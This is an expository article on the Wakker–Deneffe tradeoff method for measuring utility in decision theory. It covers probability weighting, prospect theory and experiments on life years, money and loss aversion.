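# The Wakker–Deneffe tradeoff method for measuring utility

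## Measuring utility before 1996

The tradeoff method is a procedure in decision theory for measuring utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced it in 1996, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. Earlier methods that inferred utility from choices assumed that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. Most people do not, which made the measurements less accurate.

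### Expected utility and its use in advice

A gamble gives one outcome if an event happens and another if it does not. We write (x, p; y) for a gamble that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. The simplest way to value a gamble is to average its payments, weighted by their probabilities, but people do not seem to do this. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, recalls the classic counterexample, a lottery that pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on for a large number n of steps. Each step adds $1 to the average payment, which is therefore $n, yet people will usually pay no more than about $4 for the lottery. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithms of the payments instead. As n grows, that average approaches the logarithm of 4.

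Expected utility generalises Bernoulli's proposal. It is the theory that people value a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so that (x, p; y) has the value

p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

If the utility function u is concave, meaning that it flattens out as money increases, the person is risk averse and prefers receiving a gamble's average payment for sure to taking the gamble. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Calling one outcome twice as useful as another is therefore meaningless, but ratios of utility differences are meaningful. For example, the step from 0 to 100 may add twice as much utility as the step from 100 to 200.

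A decision analyst, who advises clients on difficult choices, needs the client's utility function to apply the formula. Experts can often supply the probabilities, such as a surgeon's estimate of the chance that an operation succeeds, but only the patient can say how ten more years of life compare with twenty. An analyst who knows the patient's utilities can rank treatments that the patient would find too complicated to compare unaided.

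Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) observe in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* that the analyst uses expected utility both to calculate the best decision and to deduce utilities from the client's answers. A client may well accept the theory as a standard for good decisions but violate it when answering the questions. The analyst then applies a sound formula to the wrong utilities.

### The two standard questions

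In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst presents a gamble (x, p; y) and asks which sure outcome c is exactly as good. Under expected utility, the answer gives

u(c) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

The analyst usually starts from a worst and a best outcome and assigns them utilities 0 and 1. The certainty equivalent of a 50–50 gamble between them then has utility 1/2. The certainty equivalents of 50–50 gambles between that answer and each extreme have utilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the analyst can repeat this step to any desired precision. Using an earlier answer as an input to a later question is called chaining.

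In the probability-equivalent method, the analyst fixes all the outcomes, including a sure outcome z between y and x, and asks which winning probability p makes the gamble (x, p; y) as good as z. The equation is again u(z) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), so if y and x have utilities 0 and 1, the utility of z is p.

An easier alternative is direct scaling, in which clients rate outcomes on a scale such as 0 to 100. Wakker and Deneffe object that these ratings need not be the numbers to use in the expected-utility formula. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser might report a stretched or compressed version of their utilities.

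For an expected-utility maximiser who answers without error, the certainty-equivalent and probability-equivalent methods must agree. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by putting both questions to the same people. Some subjects first named the sure amount c that matched a gamble with a given probability p. Later they were given c and named the probability that made the gamble match it, which should again be p. Others answered in the reverse order, and the questions covered both gains and losses. All four experiments produced serious inconsistencies, whose size depended strongly on the subject's initial attitude to risk and on whether the questions concerned gains or losses. Random error could produce a bias, but not the type observed.

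### Probability weighting

One suspected cause was the treatment of probability. Psychologists who studied betting in the 1940s had already reported that people overvalue small probabilities and undervalue large ones. In probability weighting, a person treats a probability p as if it were another number, w(p), called the decision weight.

Wakker's 1989 paper explains why a theory cannot account for this simply by replacing every probability with its weight. Suppose that a probability of one half gets weight 0.4 and that utility is the square root of money. A 50–50 gamble between 101 and 100 then has the value 0.4 × 10.05 + 0.4 × 10, or about 8.02, which is the utility of roughly 64. Because the two weights sum to only 0.8, the person would choose 65 for sure over a gamble that pays at least 100.

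In the 1980s the economists John Quiggin and David Schmeidler found a repair, Quiggin for known probabilities and Schmeidler for unknown ones. In rank-dependent utility, the function w applies to the probability of receiving a given outcome or anything better, so that the weight of an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, where x is better than y, the value is

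w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y).

The better outcome gets weight w(p) and the worse outcome gets weight 1 − w(p). Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p.

The function w differs between people, but Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, describe a common shape. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with hardly any distortion near 1/3 and the most near 2/3. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1, so a sure outcome has an advantage over even a very probable one. This certainty effect affects both standard methods, because each compares a gamble with a sure outcome. An analyst who assumes expected utility attributes all of the resulting caution to the shape of the utility function. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that classical estimates make utility too concave.

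A numerical example shows by how much. Take a respondent whose utility is the square root of money and who gives the better outcome of a 50–50 gamble the weight 0.4. Offered a gamble between 100 and 484, with utilities 10 and 22, this person values it at 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.8, and so names 14.8², about 219, as the certainty equivalent. The analyst records 219 as the midpoint in utility between 100 and 484. The true midpoint has utility 16, which is an amount of 256. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no probability weighting would have named 220, so the analyst takes a square-root function for a logarithm, which is a good deal more curved. Chaining carries the error into the later answers:

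| Utility (0 at 100, 1 at 484) | Amount the analyst finds | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 142 | 169 |
| 1/2 | 219 | 256 |
| 3/4 | 313 | 361 |

The error can change the advice. Suppose this client must choose between the gamble and 230 for sure. Under expected utility, the client's true utilities make the gamble worth 256, so the client should take it. The analyst's measured utilities are distorted by the client's probability weighting and make the gamble worth only 219, so the analyst would recommend the sure amount.

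The probability-equivalent method would also make the utility function look too curved. To be indifferent between the gamble and 256 for sure, the respondent needs a winning probability whose weight is 0.5, and that probability must exceed 0.5. The analyst would therefore assign 256 a utility above 0.5.

Probability weighting alone cannot explain what Hershey and Schoemaker found, however. The respondent who names 219 for the 50–50 gamble will name a probability of one half when asked the question in reverse. The two answers are consistent, though both mislead the analyst. Hershey and Schoemaker designed their test so that any deterministic theory of this kind would predict consistent answers, with or without weighted probabilities. A shift in the reference point, the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses, fitted their results best. When the sure amount is fixed at 219, a person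 may come to see 484 as a gain of 265 and 100 as a loss of 119, and then demand a higher probability of winning.

Prospect theory can accommodate such shifts. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, and their 1992 version combined rank-dependent weighting with a reference point that separates gains from losses. In this version, people weight probabilities separately for gains and for losses, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. When both outcomes of a gamble are gains, its value is given by the rank-dependent formula above, with utility measured from the reference point.

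### Partial remedies

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a way around unknown beliefs in an essay of 1926. He began by looking for an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. If someone is indifferent between receiving a when the event happens and b when it does not, and receiving the same two outcomes the other way round, the event must have a subjective probability of one half. Now let E be such an event, and suppose that the person finds "a if E, b if not" as good as "c if E, d if not". Under expected utility the equal probabilities cancel, leaving

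u(a) − u(c) = u(d) − u(b).

The analyst has found two equal steps in utility without having to assume that the person accepts a stated probability.

Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, two philosophers and a psychologist, put the idea into practice at Stanford in 1954. They hoped to improve on the first such experiment with real money, in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had offered bets on poker dice. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Mosteller and Nogee relied on stated odds, some as awkward as 1 to 101, and had subjects choose whether to bet. The Stanford team wanted simpler odds and choices between two gambles, so that any taste or distaste for gambling itself would cancel out.

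Finding the event was difficult. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) say in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, the report behind their 1957 book, that most subjects preferred one side of a coin to the other. The team finally had dice made with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. All nineteen students in the main experiment treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within a cent. The experimenters then assigned utilities −1 and 1 to losing 4 cents and winning 6 cents, and searched for four further amounts with utilities −5, −3, 3 and 5. Only one of the essential questions involved a sure outcome. The team also derived some of the amounts a second time from different gambles, and counted a student's utility as measured only if the results agreed, as they did for fifteen of the nineteen.

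Under rank-dependent weighting, Ramsey's procedure can fail because equally likely outcomes can have unequal weights. The respondent in the example passes Ramsey's test because the better outcome gets weight 0.4, and the worse one 0.6, whichever syllable each depends on. Suppose the analyst asks what amount z would make a 50–50 gamble between z and 100 as good as one between 256 and 169. With equal weights, the answer would be 361. This respondent says about 420, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the step from 256 to 420 adds only as much utility as the step from 100 to 169. Wakker and Deneffe expect Ramsey's method to still overstate risk aversion, since the average person gives a probability of one half too little weight. Some later researchers used a probability of 1/3 instead, which helps on average but does not remove individuals' distortions.

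McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, attacked the certainty effect itself. They objected that the standard methods gave different utility functions at different probability levels, and that chaining passed on and even magnified any bias. In their lottery-equivalent method, both options are gambles and no answer feeds into the next question. The analyst looks for an indifference between (X, p; 0) and (x, q; 0). With u(0) = 0, expected utility implies

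u(x)/u(X) = p/q.

If the person weights probabilities, the true ratio is w(p)/w(q). Setting q = 1 gives the probability-equivalent question, in which weighting distorts only p. With q below 1, weighting distorts both probabilities, and the errors can partly cancel. They cancel completely only if w changes p and q in the same proportion, which an analyst cannot know beforehand. The analyst must still know the probabilities exactly.

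Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent qualities such as length or preference, offered another technique, the standard sequence. This is a list of outcomes in which each step adds the same utility, much as one measures a room by laying a rod end to end. Researchers had used standard sequences since the 1960s for options with several attributes. For example, if a worker cares about pay and commuting time, an analyst can use the difference between a 30-minute and a 40-minute commute as the rod and ask what salary would make up for the longer journey. Suppose the worker finds 33,000 with the long commute as good as 30,000 with the short one, and 37,000 with the long commute as good as 33,000 with the short one. The raises of 3,000 and 4,000 are then worth the same to the worker, as long as the values of pay and commuting time simply add up, so that the extra ten minutes matter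 equally each time. The analyst doesn't need to know how much those minutes matter. Wakker and Deneffe applied this technique to gambles, with the two possible events in place of the two attributes.

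## The 1996 proposal and its first two experiments

Wakker and Deneffe's method measures utility against a fixed difference between two outcomes under one event. The analyst asks how much more the person would need under the other event to make up for that difference, then repeats the question starting from the resulting higher outcome.

### The procedure

The analyst first fixes a probability p, a starting outcome x0 and two gauge outcomes, r and R, of which R is the better. The gauge outcomes are the rod and stay the same throughout. The first question asks what outcome x1 would make

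(x1, p; r) exactly as good as (x0, p; R).

The first gamble gives only r, instead of R, if the event does not happen, so it must give more than x0 if it does. The analyst then replaces x0 with x1 and asks for the outcome x2 that makes (x2, p; r) as good as (x1, p; R). The third question starts from x2, and so on until the sequence covers the range of interest.

To see why each step adds the same utility, let π be the decision weight of the outcome with probability p, and 1 − π that of the other outcome. The first answer implies

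π·u(x1) + (1 − π)·u(r) = π·u(x0) + (1 − π)·u(R),

which rearranges to

π·[u(x1) − u(x0)] = (1 − π)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The second answer gives the same equation one step further on:

π·[u(x2) − u(x1)] = (1 − π)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by π leaves

u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0).

The weight has cancelled out. The analyst needs two answers with the same gauge outcomes to establish that two steps are equal in utility, and can infer nothing about the shape of utility from only one. After four answers, the analyst can set u(x0) = 0 and u(x4) = 1, which gives x1, x2 and x3 utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

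The respondent in the earlier example has a utility equal to the square root of money and gives the better outcome of a 50–50 gamble the weight 0.4. With r = 0, R = 4 and x0 = 100, this person values the gamble between 100 and 4 at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. A gamble between x1 and 0 has the value 0.4·√x1, so √x1 must be 13, and the respondent answers 169. The next three answers are 256, 361 and 484. The square roots of the five amounts are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22, which are equally spaced. Under the certainty-equivalent method, the three intermediate amounts were 142, 219 and 313.

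Someone with the same utility function but a weight of 0.5 would answer 144, 196, 256 and 324. Each step adds 2 to the square root instead of 3, so the sequence covers a shorter range, but both sets of answers trace the same utility function.

The example also shows two drawbacks of the tradeoff method. Each step in utility is (1 − π)/π times the difference in utility between the gauge outcomes, r and R. The analyst can make the steps smaller by moving r and R closer together, but cannot decide in advance where the sequence will end without knowing π. The method also needs one more question than the certainty-equivalent method to find the same number of utilities, because the certainty-equivalent method assumes the weight is known.

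The analyst can read the shape of the utility function directly from the sequence. If the steps in money grow, as they do here (69, 87, 105 and 123), utility is concave. Sequences can also narrow down the formula for utility. Multiplying the respondent's first three amounts by 4 gives 400, 676 and 1,024, whose square roots are again equally spaced. Utility must be a power function or a logarithm if multiplying a standard sequence by a positive constant always produces another standard sequence, and it must be linear or exponential if adding a constant always does.

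### When the derivation holds

The derivation allows π to be unreasonable as long as it stays the same from one question to the next. For example, people who must fill in an amount tend to focus too much on the event under which they would receive it. Wakker and Deneffe point out that this does no harm if the exaggeration is the same in every question. It would distort the sequence if it changed between questions.

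Under rank-dependent utility, the weight of an outcome changes when its rank changes, so the gauge outcomes must both lie below the whole sequence or both lie above it. If the analyst ignores this and gives the same respondent the gauge outcomes 196 and 289, again starting from 100, the answers are 144, 196, 289 and about 462. The square roots of the starting amount and the four answers are 10, 12, 14, 17 and 21.5, so the steps are 2, 2, 3 and 4.5. The steps grow because the sequence outcome is at first the worse outcome of each gamble, with weight 0.6, but by the end is the better one, with weight 0.4, and the respondent then needs a larger increase to compensate. An analyst who treated these steps as equal would think the utility function is much more curved than it is.

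Under prospect theory, the sequence must also consist entirely of gains or entirely of losses, because people may weight probabilities differently for the two. In their experiments, Wakker and Deneffe kept the gauge outcomes on the same side of the reference point as the sequence, which is a simple way to stay within the theory's formula for outcomes of a single sign.

The outcome scale must also be fine enough to contain the answers. Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, call this condition solvability. It requires that if one outcome makes a gamble better than a second gamble, and another outcome makes it worse, some outcome in between makes the two gambles equally good. Amounts of money and lengths of time satisfy the condition. A short list of health states may not, unless the states are equally spaced in utility. The probability-equivalent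 method avoids this problem because it needs only a fine scale of probabilities.

None of these conditions depends on the value of p. The analyst can therefore replace the probability with an event, such as the success of an operation or a rise in the stock market, and ask which x1 makes the client indifferent between "x1 if the operation succeeds, r if not" and "x0 if it succeeds, R if not". The client's opinion of the operation's chances affects the size of the answers, but the steps remain equal in utility as long as that opinion stays the same. The word "probably" would also work in place of a number, even if two clients understand it differently.

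Real events may suit clients who find stated probabilities artificial. Wakker and Deneffe cited a 1972 experiment in which random devices, such as coloured chips in a box, usually produced more risk-averse utility functions than simulations of real decisions. But they did not claim that unknown probabilities are better in general, and they expected most people to find stated ones easier.

The method works even when the utility of money depends on the event. For example, a traveller about to leave for Japan may value a sum of money differently if the exchange rate is about to rise. The sequence then measures utility under the event that yields its outcomes, and a different sequence under the other event would show the dependence.

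### Tradeoff consistency

An analyst can check the answers by measuring the same sequence in several ways. One way is to pick a new gauge outcome s, find the outcome S that makes s and S reproduce the step from x0 to x1, and see whether they also reproduce the later steps. The analyst can also swap the two events or work down from the top of the range. Wakker and Deneffe intended the method mainly for advising clients, who can reconsider their answers if they discover a conflict.

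Under expected utility, all these measurements must agree. Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, had already stated this requirement as an axiom, which he later renamed tradeoff consistency. Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for … Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility*, illustrate it with bets on an election. Suppose that a person is indifferent within each of these pairs:

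- $310 if candidate 1 wins and $0 otherwise, or $200 if candidate 1 wins and $100 otherwise;
- $520 if candidate 1 wins and $0 otherwise, or $400 if candidate 1 wins and $100 otherwise.

Getting 310 instead of 200 makes up for the same disadvantage as getting 520 instead of 400, so the two improvements are equally good. If questions about another event implied that getting 315 instead of 200 is also as good as getting 520 instead of 400, then 310 and 315 would have the same utility, even though the person prefers more money to less. Tradeoff consistency rules out such contradictions.

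Expected utility implies the tradeoff consistency axiom, which does not mention probabilities. Wakker's 1984 theorem establishes the converse. If a person can compare all gambles, does so transitively and does not change preference abruptly when outcomes change slightly, then tradeoff consistency guarantees that the person maximises expected utility for some set of subjective probabilities.

Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections*, explains why it helps to measure utility before probability. Bruno de Finetti had proposed in 1937 to infer probabilities from betting rates. Suppose someone values at $300,000 a bet that pays $1 million if a patient has a certain kind of disease, and puts the same value on a bet that pays $1 million if the patient doesn't. De Finetti's method would give each possibility a probability of 0.3, although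 the two must sum to 1. The person may think both are equally likely but be risk averse. An analyst who has measured utility without using probabilities can tell whether risk aversion explains the low values.

The respondent in the running example violates tradeoff consistency. The step from 196 to 289 matches the step from 289 to 462 when the gauge outcomes are 196 and 289, but it matches the step from 289 to 400 when they are 0 and 4. Köbberling and Wakker (2003) showed that rank-dependent utility requires consistency only among gambles that rank the events in the same order, from best to worst outcome. Violations that occur only when this order changes therefore suggest rank-dependent utility. If violations also occur within one order, but only when some event brings a gain under one gamble and a loss under another, they suggest prospect theory.

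Köbberling and Wakker also report an informal test with 50–50 gambles. They measured a sequence of four steps starting at 10,000 with the gauge outcomes 1,000 and 8,000, then repeated the measurement with gauge outcomes above the whole sequence. The first step was the same by construction, and the later members did not differ significantly between the two sequences. Changing the wording of the questions had larger effects. Köbberling and Wakker took this as a hint that people depart from expected utility mainly by violating more basic principles, such as indifference to wording. However, rank-dependent utility predicts the same agreement between the sequences, because both pairs of gauge outcomes lay outside the sequence, so the result supports the utility measurements but does not favour expected utility over rank-dependent utility.

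### Years of life

Wakker and Deneffe ran two experiments in 1996, mainly to show that people could answer the questions. Subjects worked in groups of about ten and spent around 20 minutes filling in paper questionnaires.

The first experiment had 54 subjects: economics doctoral students in Copenhagen, and psychology students and medical residents in Leiden. They imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases and having to choose at once between two operations. Under disease 1, the gauge outcomes were 5 more years of life with the common operation and 2 with the new one. Under disease 2, the common operation gave 6 years at first, and subjects stated how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good overall. In the next question, the common operation gave that number of years under disease 2. All the years were of normal quality.

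Most subjects asked how likely each disease was. The experimenters replied that about 66% of patients with these symptoms had disease 1, but that those patients were usually older and the figure for young people was probably lower. They withheld an exact probability to test the method under difficult conditions.

Subjects then answered certainty-equivalent questions, based on 50–50 gambles between 6 years and their own x4. Twenty subjects also answered probability-equivalent questions, naming the chance of x4 (with 6 years otherwise) that would be as good as x1, x2 or x3 for sure. The experimenters dropped nine subjects for missing answers or for answers in which more years seemed worse than fewer, and another four who could find no x4 large enough within the scale, which ended at 100 years. The remaining 41 gave an average sequence of 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

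| Utility (0 at 6 years, 1 at x4) | Tradeoff answer (years) | Certainty equivalent (years) | Probability equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 1/2 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 3/4 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

Expected utility predicts that the two columns of years will match and that the probabilities will be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Instead, all three certainty equivalents were significantly below the tradeoff answers, and all three probabilities were significantly above the predicted values. Of the 20 subjects who gave probabilities, 14 gave answers above the prediction every time, and none gave answers at or below it every time.

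The tradeoff answers showed mildly concave utility. The steps averaged 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years, though much of the evidence for curvature comes from the last one. Twenty subjects made the last step longer than the third and two made it shorter, while 17 made the second step longer than the first and nine made it shorter.

### Money

The 42 subjects in the second experiment were finance researchers in Mannheim and economics students in Maastricht. They imagined choosing between two foreign investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The gauge outcomes were 10 and 80 and the sequence started at 100, in thousands of German marks for the researchers and Dutch guilders for the students. Large amounts were necessary because utility is nearly linear over small ranges. Candidate 1's party had done better in the past but was running a poor campaign, and the subjects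 received no other information about the odds.

After dropping six subjects, the experimenters had 36. The students among them asked for much larger amounts than the researchers did, with an average x4 of 1,133 compared with 709. To combine the two groups, Wakker and Deneffe expressed each answer as a fraction of the distance from x0 to x4. Linear utility would give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 for x1, x2 and x3. The averages were 0.238, 0.475 and 0.730, so utility was only slightly concave.

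This time the certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from the tradeoff answers. The first two averaged 0.216 and 0.462 on the same scale. Ten subjects had all three certainty equivalents below the corresponding tradeoff answers, and nine had all three above. The probability equivalents were again significantly too high, at about 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79, but they were much closer to the predictions than in the experiment on years.

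### Why people were more cautious about years

On the normalised scale, the tradeoff answers for years were 0.227, 0.458 and 0.695, slightly but not significantly lower than those for money. The certainty equivalents were significantly lower for years and the probability equivalents significantly higher, both indicating more risk aversion. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that utility curves about equally for years and money over the ranges they studied, and that the greater caution about years comes from larger departures from expected utility. They suspected a stronger certainty effect. An analyst who assumed expected utility would instead conclude that utility curves more strongly for years.

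The averages allow a rough check. Under rank-dependent utility, the certainty equivalent of a 50–50 gamble between x0 and x4 has a utility equal to the weight of probability 0.5. Interpolating between the average tradeoff answers puts that weight at about 0.43 for years and 0.49 for money, which fits Wakker and Deneffe's account. But if weighting also explained the probability equivalents for years, a probability of 0.535 would have a weight of only 0.25. Nobody who prefers a higher chance of winning can give 0.5 more weight than 0.535, so something else must have raised those answers. They suggest that people who have to state a probability pay more attention to probabilities, and so dislike the risky option more.

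The differences between methods could have other explanations. The tradeoff questions always came first, because the later questions used their answers, so practice, fatigue or memory of earlier amounts could have contributed. However, the order was the same in both experiments, so it does not readily explain why the certainty equivalents fell short when the outcomes were years but hardly at all when they were money. Another possible explanation is that the tradeoff questions left the odds vague, while the other questions stated them.

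The claim that utility curves equally for years and money rests on a nonsignificant difference between two small, separate groups. If the scores for years varied about as much as those for money, the difference at the midpoint would have had to be roughly 0.06 to be significant. The observed difference was 0.017, so moderately stronger curvature for years remains possible. The comparison also depends on the ranges used, since most utility functions look straighter over a shorter range, and Wakker and Deneffe describe the similarity as a coincidence. All the choices were hypothetical, so participants received no investment returns and their answers did not affect their medical care.

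Later work supports the role of probability weighting. Abdellaoui and colleagues compared utilities for money from the tradeoff method with those from certainty equivalents at two probabilities. The results agreed at 1/3, where people hardly distort probabilities on average. At 2/3, they differed when the researchers assumed expected utility but agreed once the researchers corrected for probability weighting.

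In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013) asked 80 business students to imagine 30 more years in full health and to choose between drugs that would extend their lives further. They estimated utility and the decision weight for a probability of one half together from certainty equivalents, assuming an exponential utility function. Utility for the extra years was almost linear, and pessimistic probability weighting accounted for the students' caution. This agrees with the 1996 explanation for life years, although the experiment did not include money for comparison.

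## Uses since 1999: prospect theory, health and advice

Wakker and Deneffe's two experiments measured utility for gains. Prospect theory also needs a utility function for losses, separate weighting functions for gains and losses, and a number for how much more losses count than gains. Later researchers measured all of these by building on the standard sequence.

### Losses

Under prospect theory, people become less sensitive to changes the further an outcome lies from the reference point. Utility should therefore be concave for gains and convex for losses, so increasing a loss from 100 to 200 hurts more than increasing it from 1,100 to 1,200. Most early measurements found convex utility for losses, but many assumed expected utility.

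Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, explain why assuming expected utility makes utility for losses look too convex. Suppose someone finds a sure loss of €40 as bad as a 50–50 chance of losing €100 or nothing. The gamble loses €50 on average, so under expected utility the person must have convex utility. But if the person gives the larger loss a weight of 0.4, linear utility also explains the answer. With a lower weight, utility would be concave.

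In the version of the tradeoff method that Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv used, a subject has a 33% chance of losing 1,000 French francs and otherwise loses 600. A second gamble reduces the 600-franc loss to 100, and the subject states how large the other loss must be to make the two gambles equally bad. That amount replaces the 1,000 francs in the next question.

Fennema and van Assen (1998) made early use of the method for losses in *Measuring the Utility of Losses by Means of the Tradeoff Method*. They found convex utility for losses, contrary to the usual assumption in economics. They also found a new violation of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of measuring a preference should give the same result. The utility curve they measured may therefore depend partly on how they asked the questions.

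Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv compare five such studies, including this one. Power functions fitted to utility for losses had typical exponents between 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 would be linear. With an exponent of 0.9, losing 200 is about 1.87 times as bad as losing 100. Convex utility was the most common pattern among individuals, but only 24% to 47% of subjects had it, and many others had linear or concave utility.

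### Probability weights

The tradeoff method cancels out the decision weight. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-free elicitation of utility and probability weighting functions*, showed how to recover it with a second set of questions. Once the analyst has a sequence from x0 to xn, with utilities 0 and 1, the subject names the probability p that makes (xn, p; x0) as good as xi for sure. The gamble's value is simply w(p), and the sure outcome has utility i/n, so

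w(p) = i/n.

For the respondent of the earlier examples, the sequence was 100, 169, 256, 361 and 484. Suppose this person answers the three new questions, about gambles between 484 and 100, as follows:

| Sure amount | Winning probability that makes the gamble as good | Decision weight of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 361 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The questions are ordinary probability-equivalent questions, but the analyst already knows that 256 has utility 1/2 and can therefore infer the weight of the probability 0.70 from the respondent's answer. The respondent overweights 0.18 and underweights 0.70 and 0.95.

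Abdellaoui applied the two steps to gains and losses of money. Utility was concave for gains and convex for losses. A small rise in probability mattered more when it turned an impossible outcome into a possible one, or a probable outcome into a certain one, than in the middle of the scale. The weighting function was also higher for losses than for gains. Bleichrodt and Pinto made a similar measurement for medical decisions in the same year. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) list that study among those that found the usual shape of the weighting function.

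The second step brings back a sure outcome, and with it the shifting reference point that Hershey and Schoemaker suspected. Someone who does not weight probabilities but counts losses double may come to see the sure 256 as the reference point. In utility, 484 is then a gain and 100 a loss of the same size before doubling, so this person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount when the probability of winning is 2/3. The analyst would record a weight of 1/2 for that probability, mistaking loss aversion for probability weighting.

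### Joining gains and losses

Separate sequences for gains and losses cannot measure loss aversion because each has its own unit of utility. If the analyst doubles the utility of every loss, the implied loss aversion also doubles, but the steps of the loss sequence remain equal, so the new function still fits the answers about losses. To measure loss aversion, the analyst needs at least one question that compares gains with losses.

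Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, show with an example that a single such question is not enough. Suppose someone with linear utility is indifferent between nothing and a 50–50 gamble on winning or losing the same amount. If this person gives the gain a weight of 0.5 and the loss a weight of 0.4, losses must count 1.25 times as much as gains, even though the indifference alone seems to show that they count equally.

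Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv solved the problem by first finding the probabilities that have a weight of exactly one half, one for gains and one for losses. In 2016, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt, L'Haridon and van Dolder published a shorter method that needs no such probabilities. The analyst chooses a gain G and an event, such as drawing a red ball, and asks three questions:

- What loss L makes "G if red, L if not" as good as nothing?
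- What sure gain x1 is as good as "G if red, nothing if not"?
- What sure loss y1 is as bad as "nothing if red, L if not"?

Let a be the weight of the gain and b the weight of the loss. With the utility of the reference point set to 0, the answers imply

a·u(G) + b·u(L) = 0, u(x1) = a·u(G) and u(y1) = b·u(L).

Therefore u(x1) = −u(y1), whatever the weights are. The gain x1 is exactly as good as the loss y1 is bad.

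The ratio of the two amounts, x1/(−y1), estimates loss aversion as Köbberling and Wakker defined it in 2005, which is how much steeper utility is just below the reference point than just above it. For example, *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) describes a person who is indifferent between an expected lifespan and a 50–50 gamble on living 5 years longer or 3 years less. If an even chance of 5 extra years is worth 2 sure years, and an even chance of losing 3 years is as bad as losing 1 for sure, the loss aversion coefficient is 2.

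The analyst then extends both sides with the tradeoff method. For gains, the analyst fixes one loss as a gauge outcome and finds a second, larger loss such that the difference between the two offsets the step from 0 to x1. The same pair of losses then produces x2, x3 and so on. A pair of gains produces the sequence of losses in the same way. Because each question now mixes gains and losses, the two weights need not sum to 1, but their ratio stays the same and still cancels out. Together, the gains and losses form one sequence that runs through the reference point.

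### Loss aversion for small stakes

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used this method to test an objection from the psychologists Eyal Ert and Ido Erev. In one of Ert and Erev's experiments, 78% of subjects turned down an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels, about $30, but only 52% turned down the same bet for 10 shekels. Ert and Erev concluded that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. Under prospect theory, the subjects' choices could also reflect different probability weights for gains and losses, or utility that flattens faster for one than for the other.

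The new experiment had 266 students in Rotterdam. One group answered questions starting from a gain of €2,000 and the other from €10, with every other amount also 200 times smaller. Each subject considered hypothetical bets on an urn with five red and five black balls and on an urn with an unknown mixture. The analysis left out one subject because of a computer crash and 23 who chose clearly worse options at critical early steps, leaving 242.

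| Urn | Stakes | Median loss-aversion coefficient | Loss averse | Gain seeking | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Small | 1.24 | 78 | 20 | 22 |
| Known | Large | 1.35 | 73 | 35 | 14 |
| Unknown | Small | 1.33 | 86 | 20 | 14 |
| Unknown | Large | 1.44 | 77 | 34 | 11 |

All four medians were significantly above 1, and the differences between small and large stakes were not significant. When Bleichrodt and L'Haridon fitted a line through the median gains and losses of the whole sequence, however, loss aversion was significantly lower for small stakes, with coefficients of about 1.4 compared with 1.7. Loss aversion was therefore still present at €10, but perhaps weaker. Because €10 is about four times as much as the 10 shekels Ert and Erev used, loss aversion could still disappear at stakes below €10.

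The coefficients are well below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. They are also consistent with choices that seem to contradict loss aversion. For example, 81% of subjects would have accepted an even chance of winning €2,000 or losing €500, which is unsurprising with a coefficient of 1.35.

### Separating measurement from advice

An analyst who has measured all these quantities can use prospect theory to predict what a client will choose. For advising the client, however, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker argued in 2001 that analysts should use prospect theory to remove distortions from the measured utilities and then use expected utility to make the decision.

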